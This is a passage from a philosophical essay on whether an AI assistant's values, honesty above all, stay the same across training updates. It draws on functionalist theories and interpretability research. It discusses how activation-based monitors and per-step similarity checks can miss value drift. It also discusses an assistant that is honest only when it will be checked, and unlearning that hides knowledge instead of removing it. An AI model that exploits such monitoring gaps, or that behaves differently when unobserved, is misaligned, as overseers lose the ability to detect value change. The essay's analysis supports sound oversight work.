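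Even if a neuron has only one job, a single fact or value may depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert modules of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The small share that remains can still be a large number of neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token, or about 14,000, while the largest needed only 21.5 per cent, or about 286,000.

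These findings weaken the case for step 1 in large language models, because single neurons often have a natural interpretation. But they do not show that these models have one node for each proposition, as a semantic network does. The assistant's honesty might depend on thousands of neurons, each with a fairly clear function, such as detecting that a sentence contradicts an earlier message. Kindness could depend on some of the same neurons, such as those that represent how a reader will understand a sentence. The two values could then have separate roles and still be hard to change separately.

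Most of this evidence concerns words and facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to values. It compares each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and some of these models showed emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training. If so, checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning may have much more in common than Networks A and B did. The claim that two networks with the same belief share nothing describable in terms of units would then not apply to them.

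Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Trying to train away the assistant's wish to please users could have a similar result. The assistant would choose as if it had lost that value and kept its honesty, until some unusual request triggered the wish again.

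## Approximate and partial roles

Premise 2 identifies a value's role with its full causal profile, so any difference in causes or effects makes a different role. Functionalists needed a looser standard long before anyone applied functionalism to networks, because they wanted mental terms to apply even if the theory defining them contained some mistakes. They could let a state qualify if it fits most of the theory, or define the state by only some of the theory's clauses.

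### Satisfying most of the clauses

Suppose Lewis's detective gets one detail wrong and says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37. His story is then true of nobody, but the listeners would still conclude that Y is Peacock. Lewis therefore lets the terms of a theory name whatever comes nearest to fitting it, provided that it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He found this idea "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". For common-sense psychology he was more specific, and built the definition from every combination that contains most of the platitudes.

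Five clauses are enough to show how this works. Let x be a state of the assistant, and suppose we already know which of its states are beliefs and which one is its wish to please users.

- C₁: x makes the assistant less likely to write a sentence that it believes to be false.
- C₂: x weakens the effect of a user's request for such a sentence.
- C₃: x makes the assistant go back and correct falsehoods it has already written.
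- C₄: x makes the assistant admit when its own work has failed.
- C₅: x is just as effective when the assistant is sure that nobody will check.

If a state has to satisfy at least four of the five, then x is the assistant's honesty only if:

(C₁ & C₂ & C₃ & C₄) ∨ (C₁ & C₂ & C₃ & C₅) ∨ (C₁ & C₂ & C₄ & C₅) ∨ (C₁ & C₃ & C₄ & C₅) ∨ (C₂ & C₃ & C₄ & C₅)

The symbol ∨ means "or", and each bracket leaves out one clause. Of the four states compared here, two are from different checkpoints, and the other two exist together in a third checkpoint.

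| Clause | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C₂ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C₃ | no | yes | no | yes |
| C₄ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C₅ | yes | no | yes | yes |

The states at the earlier and later checkpoints both qualify, although they share only C₁, C₂ and C₄. If a state must satisfy k of n clauses, two qualifying states are guaranteed to share only 2k − n of them, which here is 8 − 5 = 3. If "most" means more than half, two states could each satisfy 51 clauses out of 100 and share only two.

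The state at the later checkpoint qualifies even though it fails C₅, the clause meant to exclude an assistant that cares only about examiners' marks. Lewis allowed that some clauses might be indispensable, and we could require C₅ and any three of the others. We would then have to justify giving C₅ special status.

A lower threshold can let more than one state qualify. Suppose state X keeps false claims out of the texts that users request, while state Y makes the assistant admit its errors. If the threshold is four, neither state qualifies and the assistant has no honesty value. Lowering it to three lets both qualify, and because they are equally near to filling the role, the word "honesty" names nothing under Lewis's 1972 rule. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* points out that no functionalist claims that every role we can write down has a unique occupant. A role in physics can sometimes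 be proved to have only one occupant, as with simultaneity, but nobody has such a proof for a value in a network.

Under Lewis's rule, whether a state fills a role also depends on what other states are present. Suppose the state at the later checkpoint, which satisfies four of the five clauses, counts as the assistant's honesty because no other state comes as close. If further training adds a state that satisfies all five, "honesty" then names the new state. The old state is no longer honesty, even if its own causes and effects have not changed.

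Counting how many clauses a state satisfies helps only if the clauses are already rough. If they specified a full causal profile exactly, an update that teaches the assistant postal codes could make most of them false at once, and the state would fall below any threshold. The value survives the update because the five clauses use phrases such as "less likely", and the permission to fail one clause isn't needed.

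### Choosing the clauses that define a value

Papineau objects that Lewis gives every clause the same weight, and that "more than half" is too precise for the way people use words. The number of clauses is also partly arbitrary, because we could split C₃ into one clause about facts and another about figures. Papineau suggests ranking clauses by how much they matter to the definition and requiring a reasonably high score. Suppose C₁ and C₅ are worth three points each, the others one point each, and the pass mark is seven out of nine. The state at the earlier checkpoint then passes with eight points, and the one at the later checkpoint fails with six. State X also passes, with seven, and its rival Y fails with five.

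The weights settle every case only because we chose them to do so. Anyone who gives some clauses no weight and defines honesty by the rest faces the same difficulty. Block (1998), in *Holism*, says that such a definition of pain would identify pain as the state with certain listed causal relations. The hard part is deciding which relations to list.

The traditional answer relies on a distinction between analytic claims, which are true solely because of what words mean, and synthetic claims, whose truth also depends on how the world is. If C₁ were analytic and C₃ synthetic, C₁ would help to define honesty, and C₃ would merely describe something that honest agents tend to do. But Quine and his followers deny that there is a clear distinction. Block adds that this should worry holists too. If only analytic clauses can help define a state, and no clause is analytic, then no clause helps to define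 the state, whereas holists claim that all of them do.

Papineau accepts that there is no sharp line but thinks we can still learn a lot about which clauses count. We can ask people who use a word what they would say if a particular clause turned out to be false. If no state of the assistant satisfied C₁, they would presumably say that it doesn't value honesty. If only C₃ failed, they might call it honest but careless. They might be unsure about other clauses, and Papineau takes this uncertainty to show that the definition itself is unsettled there.

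A definition of this kind also doesn't make claims about the assistant true by definition. If C₅ helps define honesty, we still have to find out whether the assistant has any state that works when nobody is checking. The definition only gives us a name for that state if it exists and meets the other conditions.

There is no agreed definition even of pain, and Block warns that success with pain would not necessarily carry over to states with content. Believing that you will win the lottery and wanting to win it plausibly have different roles, because only the belief leads to test-driving a Ferrari. This difference distinguishes the belief from the desire, but it doesn't explain what makes either of them about the lottery. A definition of the assistant's honesty therefore needs some clauses that make the state a value and others that make it a value placed on honesty.

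*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) uses such a list. It counts a system's states as belonging to its self because of their roles in memory, self-representation, evaluation and action. On this account, a system has the same functional self as a historical person if it holds that person's memories, beliefs and goals as its own "in equivalent causal roles". The list narrows down which roles matter but leaves open how closely two roles must match to be equivalent.

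### Theories at several levels

According to Block, the philosophers William Lycan and Georges Rey propose constructing functional theories of the mind at different levels. A theory at one of these levels would define pain without distinguishing people who say "damn" from people who say "darn". Lycan and Rey expect empirical psychology to determine which level that is.

Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, illustrates levels of function with ink on paper, a computer monitor and a voice. All three present words to people, so at a coarse level they have the same function. A finer level separates what is seen from what is heard, and a still finer one picks out digital displays, which all use pixels. For the assistant, a coarse theory might include only the fact that some state counts against false sentences. A finer one would describe how the assistant detects them, and the finest would list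 the weights. Learning postal codes would change only very fine descriptions.

This proposal replaces a question about the meaning of "honesty" with one that researchers can investigate. They could prefer the level whose generalizations best predict, for example, whether training on ethical advice will make a model more honest about its code. But a different level may better predict how the model responds to flattery. A level also determines how much detail a theory includes, but not which clauses define a value. C₃ and C₅ are about equally coarse, so choosing a level would not settle whether an honest assistant has to correct its past mistakes, or whether it has to be honest when unobserved.

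### Desire as a part of learning

Timothy Schroeder makes a much more definite choice in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). People who want something usually try to get it, enjoy getting it, and become more likely to repeat whatever led to it. Schroeder holds that only the last of these, the connection with reward-based learning, makes a state a desire. In this kind of learning, a signal strengthens the tendencies that preceded it, and Schroeder identifies the human signal with the release of dopamine by certain cells deep in the brain. Wanting a friend to visit is being organised so that representing the visit helps produce this signal. Motivation and pleasure are normal effects of a desire but not part of what it is. Schroeder's case draws heavily on neuroscience, so it does not depend on a list of analytic truths about desire.

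The theory has surprising implications for a network that no longer receives a reward signal. Suppose a training program gives honest replies high scores and uses the scores to adjust an assistant's weights. The developers then freeze the weights and release the assistant. It still leaves false claims out of the job references it writes, but it no longer receives scores or learns from what it does. If a desire requires a working system of reward-based learning, the assistant lost its desire to be honest when training ended, although its weights and replies stayed the same. A copy with identical weights that was still in training would have kept the desire.

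A defender of the theory could answer that the assistant would learn from honest replies again if training resumed. But what it learned would depend on the training program, which the developers could set to reward flattery instead. In much reinforcement learning, a program or a separate model outside the network also determines the reward, so the assistant's own representation of honesty may never have helped to produce the reward signal. In that case, the theory implies that the assistant had no desire for honesty even during training, or that the desire belonged to a larger system that included the program.

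Schroeder's theory is about desires in creatures that keep learning, and it may be right about them. It is a poor guide to values in the sense of lasting states that steer choices, because a frozen network can have such states and the theory leaves steering out of its definition. In animals, the states that steer choices also affect learning, so people who talk about desires have rarely had to decide which role matters more, but freezing a network's weights separates the two by stopping the learning while the states still steer choices.

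### Core and total realizers

A coarse description of a role leaves open which part of a network plays it. In 1981, Sydney Shoemaker distinguished the core realizer of a mental state from its total realizer. The core realizer of human pain might be the activity of certain nerve fibres. The total realizer also includes the connections that give this activity the causes and effects of pain. Without those connections, the same fibres could be just as active in a laboratory dish and nobody would be in pain.

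Pober identifies mental states with core realizers. A liquid-crystal screen and a cathode-ray screen work differently, but each has a component that lights up pixels, and Pober treats that component as the display. The same kind of core can therefore be part of different mechanisms. This would help in comparing checkpoints, because almost any update changes the total realizer of the assistant's honesty, which includes all the weights that produce the relevant activations or turn them into choices. The core might be a direction in activation space or a set of neurons, and it could survive many updates.

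But an intact core is not enough to preserve a value. Suppose an update reverses some later weights, so that activations which used to make false sentences less likely now make them more likely. The direction is the same, but it is no longer part of honesty. In Pober's theory, a core counts as a given mental state only because of its relation to a wider role. So we still need to know how much of the wider role can change while the state remains the same.

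### Neurons for built-in and prompted values

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for directions and neurons that could be cores of this kind. They took ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, including benevolence, power, achievement and security. They collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and had open models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise one of the values. Another model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They call the resulting direction "intrinsic" if the model had no instruction and "prompted" if it had one.

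To test the directions, they added a multiple of each one to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire about its values. They also tested what was left of each direction after they had removed the part that lay along the other. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, the average changes on a six-point scale across five languages were:

| Direction added | Change in score |
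|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 |
| Prompted | +2.21 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.47 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.62 |

When the part shared by the two directions was removed, the built-in direction lost most of its effect, while the prompted direction kept nearly three-quarters of its effect. Han and colleagues found that prompting adds something similar for all ten values, which seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions.

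They next selected the neurons whose outputs contributed most to the two directions and sorted them into shared, intrinsic-only and prompted-only groups. Shared neurons were the most numerous at every cut-off they tried. When they multiplied the activations of shared neurons by seven, the average score rose by 1.44, compared with 0.39 for intrinsic-only neurons and 0.86 for prompted-only ones. The groups differed less in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, where a multiplier of two raised the average score by 0.72 for shared neurons, 0.47 for intrinsic-only ones and 0.64 for prompted-only ones. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, scores fell on average for all three groups, and even in English the shared neurons had no advantage.

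In the larger models, then, these directions and neurons affect how a model presents its values, even in languages that the researchers did not use to find them. On a separate test of power-seeking, adding the intrinsic direction for power raised the 7-billion-weight model's score by 6.6 per cent, and adding the one for benevolence lowered it by 3.2 per cent.

Finding a direction for power doesn't show that the model values power. The researchers found directions for all ten values in the same model, including values that conflict. A direction for power shows that the model can produce replies that express a concern for power. To value power, the model would need weights that activate this direction when it has a choice to make. In Shoemaker's terms, a model could contain the core of a value without the rest of its realizer. The directions may also partly reflect the subjects of the questions.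 For example, Han and colleagues illustrate achievement by contrasting a reply about how to get a higher salary with one about how to stop judging oneself by productivity.

It is also unclear which direction or set of neurons would be the core. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to detect from the activations whether a reply expressed a value, and they did so with high accuracy. When the classifiers' directions were used to steer the 7-billion-weight model, the intrinsic ones raised its scores by 1.72 points, while the differences between averages raised them by 2.41 at the same strength. So the direction that best detects a value may not be the one that does most to produce it, and different directions could best fit different clauses of a role.

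The set of shared neurons has no natural boundary either. It contained 5,663 neurons with the strictest filter and 36,929 with the loosest. Lewis discusses a similar problem in *Many, but almost one* (1999). A cloud's droplets thin out gradually, so many slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. Lewis replies that these collections overlap so much that they are almost one thing. This reply is less convincing for a set of neurons that can be over six times larger under one filter than another. An automated method also found a recognisable connection with values in only 8.7 per cent of the neurons it examined under the strict filter and 5.0 per cent under the loose one.

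Whether the built-in and prompted versions of a value are the same value depends on the clauses we choose. The two versions have similar effects on questionnaire answers but somewhat different triggers. Neurons specific to built-in achievement respond to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks, while those specific to prompted values respond more to definitions and keywords, such as "threat" in the case of security. The two versions would count as one value under a definition that gives most weight to effects, but as two under one that gives most weight to triggers. Han and colleagues compared replies within a single model, so we can't tell from their results how much of this shared machinery would survive further training.

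### When a vague threshold matters

If the clauses are rough, the case of the unrelated fact is easy to handle. After the assistant learns the postal codes, its honesty still satisfies every clause it satisfied before, so it counts as the same value whether we require most of the clauses or a chosen few.

The same roughness can hide a real change in the slow slide. Suppose that without its honesty the assistant would leave out requested falsehoods in only 10 per cent of cases. C₁ requires only that honesty make false sentences less likely, so it stays true while the assistant's actual rate falls from 98 to 48 per cent, by 0.05 percentage points per update. The loss would make C₁ false only if C₁ specified a minimum strength for honesty's effect.

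If the minimum is 90 per cent, the assistant reaches it after (98 − 90) / 0.05 = 160 updates and falls below it with the next one. The 161st update did no more damage than any other, so it may seem arbitrary to say that honesty ended there. We could instead use a vague minimum, somewhere between 95 and 85 per cent. The assistant then clearly meets the standard for the first 60 updates and clearly fails it after 260, with no definite answer in between. Both versions classify the final checkpoint correctly. They also avoid the transitivity problem, because they compare each checkpoint with a fixed standard rather than with the previous checkpoint.

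Papineau argues that a vague definition is usually harmless. Suppose C₁ and C₅ definitely help define honesty, but it is unsettled whether the other three clauses do. If only one state satisfies C₁ and C₅, and it also satisfies the other three, then "honesty" names that state whichever of those three we include in the definition. *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* likewise argues that the interpretation of a language can stay continuous over time even if the meanings of its terms are not fully determinate.

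The vagueness starts to matter when only some of the clauses that used to go together still hold. People once thought that electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, were both fluids. Neither turned out to be one, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. Papineau doubts that anything about the two cases made this usage right, and suspects that it depended more on whether the scientists wanted to continue a tradition or break with it. We could easily face such decisions about values after training. If an update left C₁ and C₅ true but stopped the assistant from admitting its failures, there might be no fact about whether it still valued honesty until someone refined the definition.

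Developers and regulators can prepare for this by deciding which clauses are indispensable and how strong each effect must be. They may reasonably set a higher minimum for an assistant that writes medical records than for one that writes fiction. But any fixed minimum will miss some changes. An assistant that falls from 98 to 91 per cent still passes a test set at 90, although it now lets through more than four times as many of the falsehoods that users request. Recording that loss requires a measure of how similar the two roles are, as well as a rule for when they count as the same.

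## Similarity of role in place of sameness

If we ask how similar two checkpoints' values are, instead of whether they are the same, we can record losses that a fixed threshold misses. The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in 1973, and Ned Block, in 1986, suggested this kind of reply to holism. Block describes it as replacing the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with a scale of similarity, which may have several dimensions.

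Applied to values, the proposal replaces premise 4, that states with different roles are different values, with the claim that a slightly different role makes a slightly different value. After learning the postal codes, the assistant has almost exactly the value it had before. After the slow slide, its value is much less similar to the original. Likewise, when the historian accepts the sentence about Bernini and later rejects it, she rejects something very close to what she once accepted.

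Block compares this with degrees of belief. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred unrelated statements. The probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. If we can only say that she believes a statement or doesn't, she seems to contradict herself, because she believes each statement but not that all are true. The contradiction disappears once we use degrees. In the same way, the assistant's honesty can change with every update and still last for months. But Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are or how they relate.

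### Whether similarity can do the work of sameness

Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that degrees of similarity would be of little use even if we could measure them. Explanations of what people do usually require the same content to occur in several states. If someone wants a diamond and believes that only saving money will get her one, she will try to save. If she believes that saving will get her something similar to a diamond, such as an imitation, she may not bother. Similar situations can also call for opposite responses, as when two landscapes differ only in that one contains a tiger. Things that are merely similar are similar in some respect, and what happens next can depend on which respect.

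The objection applies to values too. The assistant that cares only about examiners' marks has a value much like honesty, except when it is sure that nobody will check.

A degree of similarity can predict a lot if we state the respect in which two things are similar, and very little otherwise. For example, two springs of nearly equal stiffness stretch by nearly equal amounts under the same weight. Similarly, suppose two checkpoints leave out falsehoods they were asked to include at rates that differ by at most one percentage point, both when someone will check and when nobody will. A developer who knows how the first behaves in those situations then knows roughly how the second will. So the proposal needs a list of respects and a way to measure similarity in each.

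### Positions in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought neural networks supplied such a measure. On his view, a representation's meaning depends on its position in activation space, and nearby positions have similar meanings. He illustrated this with a simplified space for faces, in which each dimension stands for a property that people notice, such as the width of the nose. Faces that look alike have neighbouring points. Churchland thought a realistic space would need at least twenty dimensions.

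Fodor and Lepore had already objected in their 1992 book that this only makes sense within a single space. To compare your concept with mine, we first have to know that your dimensions are the same as mine. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again". In an example from their later paper, you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that my space lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't specify how much that matters. People may also give different weights to the dimensions they share. One person may think being well read matters for philosophers but not for engineers, and another may think the reverse.

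The problem is smaller for two checkpoints of one network, because each neuron in the first has an obvious counterpart in the second. But the counterpart may play a different role. Fodor and Lepore note that even brains with the same neurons need not be in the same states by any functional standard. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions from earlier training, which suggests that most neurons keep their roles through fine-tuning but doesn't guarantee it for the neurons behind any particular value.

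### Comparing distances between activations

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered the 1992 objection by comparing distances between activations instead of matching dimensions. They give two networks the same inputs and record the hidden activations. Within each network, they measure the distance between every pair of activation points, then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. If inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other, the correlation is high, even if one network has three hidden units and the other has ten.

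Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample had twelve readings of how strongly it reflected light of different wavelengths. They encoded the data in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. One encoding gave the readings as decimals, another as binary digits and a third as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth replaced the readings with the sample's three-digit serial number, which carried some information about colour because the samples were in colour order. For each encoding they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

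Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the three encodings based on readings were above 0.8, and correlations between these networks and the serial-number networks were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten units, networks that shared an encoding had an average correlation of 0.934. The average correlation between hidden and input distances was only 0.23 for the readings and 0.33 for the serial numbers, so the hidden layers were not simply copying the inputs.

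The experiment answers the objection about the number of dimensions, but it is weaker evidence that creatures with different senses end up with similar representations. The encodings based on readings were already alike. The binary version had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of the other two, which had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other. Only the serial numbers were a very different encoding, and in the second experiment, networks trained on them had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on readings. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training was the most likely reason for this low correlation.

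### The reply and what remains of it

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland, who had welcomed these results, was confusing two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are the activity levels of neurons, whereas those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. You and I might both place rocks at the same point for hardness, colour and weight, while you also have a dimension for being alive and think that rocks are livelier than turtles. Our concepts would match on every dimension we share, yet they hardly seem similar. Fodor and Lepore added that a pattern of activity in a group of neurons that makes an animal flee might do something else, or nothing, if the same neurons were wired into a larger brain.

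In this reply, Fodor and Lepore argue mainly against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare two spaces of different sizes by finding a copy of the smaller one inside the larger. Laakso and Cottrell's correlations don't require such a copy, so the reply doesn't show that their measure is undefined. But the example of the fleeing animal counts against any measure that uses only activations, because such a measure ignores what the activations cause.

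Distances also don't determine which point represents what. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, argues that the measure allows more than one translation between networks. This can happen in the small network in which honesty and kindness share two hidden units. Its activations are (0, 0) for a harmless true sentence, (1, 1) for a false one, (1, −1) for a hurtful one and (2, 0) for one that is both false and hurtful. If we swap the labels "false" and "hurtful", every distance stays the same. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this ambiguity by labelling each point with the input that produced it, so causes outside the hidden layer help determine what the point represents. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, develops Churchland's approach and argues that a network's outputs help fix content as well as its inputs.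 A functionalist would expect this, since a role consists of both causes and effects.

### Similar activations with different functions

If we compare hidden activations and leave out their effects, we can miss a change in values, as happens in the same small network. Its resistance to writing a sentence was R = 2h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a − b, a registers falsehood and b registers hurt. The update that destroyed its honesty changed only the outgoing weights. Every hidden activation stayed the same, so Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a perfect correlation between the network before and after the update.

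Suppose instead that an update changes the hidden layer so that h₁ = 10a and h₂ = b, with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 1. The resistance is still 0.3 × 10a + b = 3a + b, so the network responds to every sentence as before. But the distances between its hidden activations have changed a great deal.

| Update | R before (false, hurtful, both) | R after | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outgoing weights | 3, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
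| New hidden layer | 3, 1, 4 | 3, 1, 4 | 0.50 |

On this measure, the assistant that lost its honesty has changed less than the one that kept it.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this kind of mismatch is general in linear networks with one hidden layer. If W₁ stands for the incoming weights and W₂ for the outgoing ones, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. We can apply any reversible transformation Q to the hidden layer and undo it in the outgoing weights:

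(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

A network's hidden activations can change without changing its output. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still performed its task perfectly. They also took a network with 1,024 nonlinear hidden units that classified handwritten digits, and made its activations for 1,024 images look like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

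These results matter to anyone who monitors a value by reading activations. Braun and colleagues trained a simple decoder to read a linear network's hidden layer, then let the weights drift in ways that kept the network's output the same. The decoder quickly became inaccurate. A monitor for the assistant's honesty could fail in the same way while the assistant remained honest.

Similar activations indicate similar functions under some conditions. Braun and colleagues proved that if a linear network's weights are as robust as possible to small random changes, the task fixes the similarities between its hidden activations. Neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noisy inputs guarantees this. Ordinary training may favour robust solutions, which could be why Laakso and Cottrell's networks agreed so closely. The elephants were constructed deliberately, so they show that activations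 and function can be separated, but not how often training separates them. Still, a high correlation is evidence of a shared value only if we have some reason to think the networks' solutions are constrained in this way.

Researchers now have many other ways to compare activations, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods". Many of these methods, like Laakso and Cottrell's, test whether two systems arrange their responses in the same shape. A different formula for comparing shapes would not detect the first update in the table, because the hidden activations before and after it are identical.

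### Measuring movement in traits and stances

Some recent studies measure movement along particular directions instead of comparing whole shapes. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity. To calculate it, they scale both directions to length 1, multiply them term by term and add the products. The sum is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

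*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes each checkpoint by how far its activations have moved along seven trait directions, including harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking. Most of the movement was along a single combination of these directions, mainly toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Four model families largely shared this combination, with cosine similarities to the pooled version of 0.81 to 0.96. But under full fine-tuning, the distance moved stopped growing by the tenth step in all four families, and after that it no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

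Activations can also move because of fine-tuning itself, whatever trait it targets. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model in 24 ways, each for a different trait, and measured how its average activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, and a direction common to all the fine-tuned models made up about half the length of each shift. Even traits that the behavioural tests predicted to be opposites did not shift activations in opposite directions. Comparing whole activations instead of shifts can be even less informative. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that whole activations stayed highly aligned after substantial fine-tuning, so a cosine similarity near 1 between two checkpoints is compatible with a large change in what the model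 chooses.

Bhatia and colleagues avoid this problem because their drift magnitude compares the stances models take in their replies. Ordinary preference data had changed the models little, so the researchers built a dataset with a much stronger contrast between replies. Another model wrote a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts, and the researchers labelled either the supporting or the opposing replies as preferred.

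They then trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with three methods. When the preferred replies supported immigration, the drift magnitude for support was 0.53 with direct preference optimization, 0.15 with a variant called SimPO and 0.00 with proximal policy optimization (PPO). When the preferred replies opposed immigration, PPO changed support by only −0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to a penalty that grows as the model's replies become less like those of the model before this stage of training. When they weakened the penalty, the values drifted further.

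This measure would detect a reversal of the model's stance and would be unaffected by a rebuilt hidden layer. But like any measure that compares only replies, it would also count a new way of pursuing the same values as drift. To avoid this, we would have to compare choices made with the same beliefs, as researchers do when they measure how similar reward functions are.

### Small turns that add up

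A direction in activation space can also change gradually, as the assistant's honesty does in the slow slide. Suppose researchers identify the direction that tracks falsehood at each checkpoint, and its cosine similarity to the previous checkpoint's direction is always 0.999. The direction then turns by only about 2.56 degrees at each step, but if every turn goes the same way, after 35 steps it has turned nearly 90 degrees and is almost perpendicular to where it began.

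| Steps | Angle from the start, all turns the same way | Cosine similarity to the start | Average similarity if each turn goes a random way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6° | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 25.6° | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 51.3° | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 35 | 89.7° | 0.005 | 0.97 |

An activation that lay wholly along the original direction would score almost zero on the final one. The angle between the two directions doesn't by itself show whether the assistant is still as honest. If later layers still responded only to the original direction, they would stop opposing false sentences. If they had changed to respond to the final direction, the assistant could be as honest as ever, and this would be a case of new wiring.

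The table also shows why similarity isn't transitive. If we count directions as similar when their cosine is at least 0.999, every checkpoint is similar to the next, but the first is not similar to the last. The respect in which things are similar can also change from one step to the next. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions. Gradual change is therefore a paradox if each update preserves the same value, but not on the graded view, where each update preserves only a similar one.

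Small steps do limit how far a direction can have turned, because angles obey the triangle inequality. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) derives the corresponding limits for cosines, and *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) gives one in this form:

sim(x, y) ≥ cos(arccos sim(x, z) + arccos sim(z, y))

Here sim is the cosine similarity, arccos converts it to an angle, and z is a checkpoint between x and y. The limit holds as long as the two angles add up to no more than 180 degrees. To guarantee a similarity of 0.9 after a thousand updates, a developer would have to keep the change in angle at each update below about 0.026 degrees, a cosine of about 0.9999999.

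Whether real turns add up depends on whether something keeps pushing the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which concerns traits that one model picks up from another's outputs, drift lasts only if the signal favouring the trait stays stronger than the fluctuations along the training path. Users who steadily reward flattery could supply such a signal, but training on a succession of unrelated tasks might not. In *ACLArena* (2026), researchers trained a model on four kinds of task, one after another, and found that the weight changes from the four stages were almost exactly perpendicular, with cosines within 0.004 of zero. But perpendicular weight changes could still weaken the same value.

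The turns can also be far smaller than 2.56 degrees. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions for ordinary concepts, such as "breakfast" and "police", during training with PPO. At step 200, the directions plotted for one late layer had cosine similarities of between 0.967 and 0.982 to the original model's, or turns of about 11 to 15 degrees. Spread evenly over 200 steps, even the larger turn comes to less than a tenth of a degree per step. At that rate, a check that compared each step with the one before and flagged any similarity below 0.999 would have flagged nothing, even if training had continued until the directions were perpendicular to where they began.

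### The choice of a reference

A fixed reference, such as the first checkpoint, is better than the previous checkpoint for detecting gradual change like the slow slide. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one can still help locate a sudden change.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the first can still miss some movement. Two checkpoints that have each turned 30 degrees from the first, in opposite directions, are equally similar to it but 60 degrees from each other. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) deals with this by comparing every checkpoint both with the first and with all the others, using the same set of inputs each time. With 20 checkpoints, that makes 190 pairs.

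Researchers also need to know how much of a difference comes from the measurement itself. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) splits the examples of each concept in half, estimates the concept's direction separately from each half and checks how well the two estimates agree. The paper studies how directions change from layer to layer, but the same check applies to changes during training. If two estimates of the honesty direction at one checkpoint have a cosine similarity of only 0.95, a similarity of 0.95 between two checkpoints is no evidence that the direction changed.

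Developers will sometimes have good reason to replace the reference, for example after deliberately making the assistant more honest. But each replacement resets the measured loss to zero. If a developer allows a loss of five percentage points per release and adopts each new release as the reference, ten releases can take the assistant from 98 to 48 per cent without breaking the rule. A minimum standard that stays the same when the reference changes would prevent this, so a graded measure works best alongside a threshold on the clauses that define the value.

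Even with a permanent reference, all these measures would give a perfect score to the assistant that moved to an office where green ticks mean something else, because every input still produces the same activations and reply.

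## Narrow and wide roles

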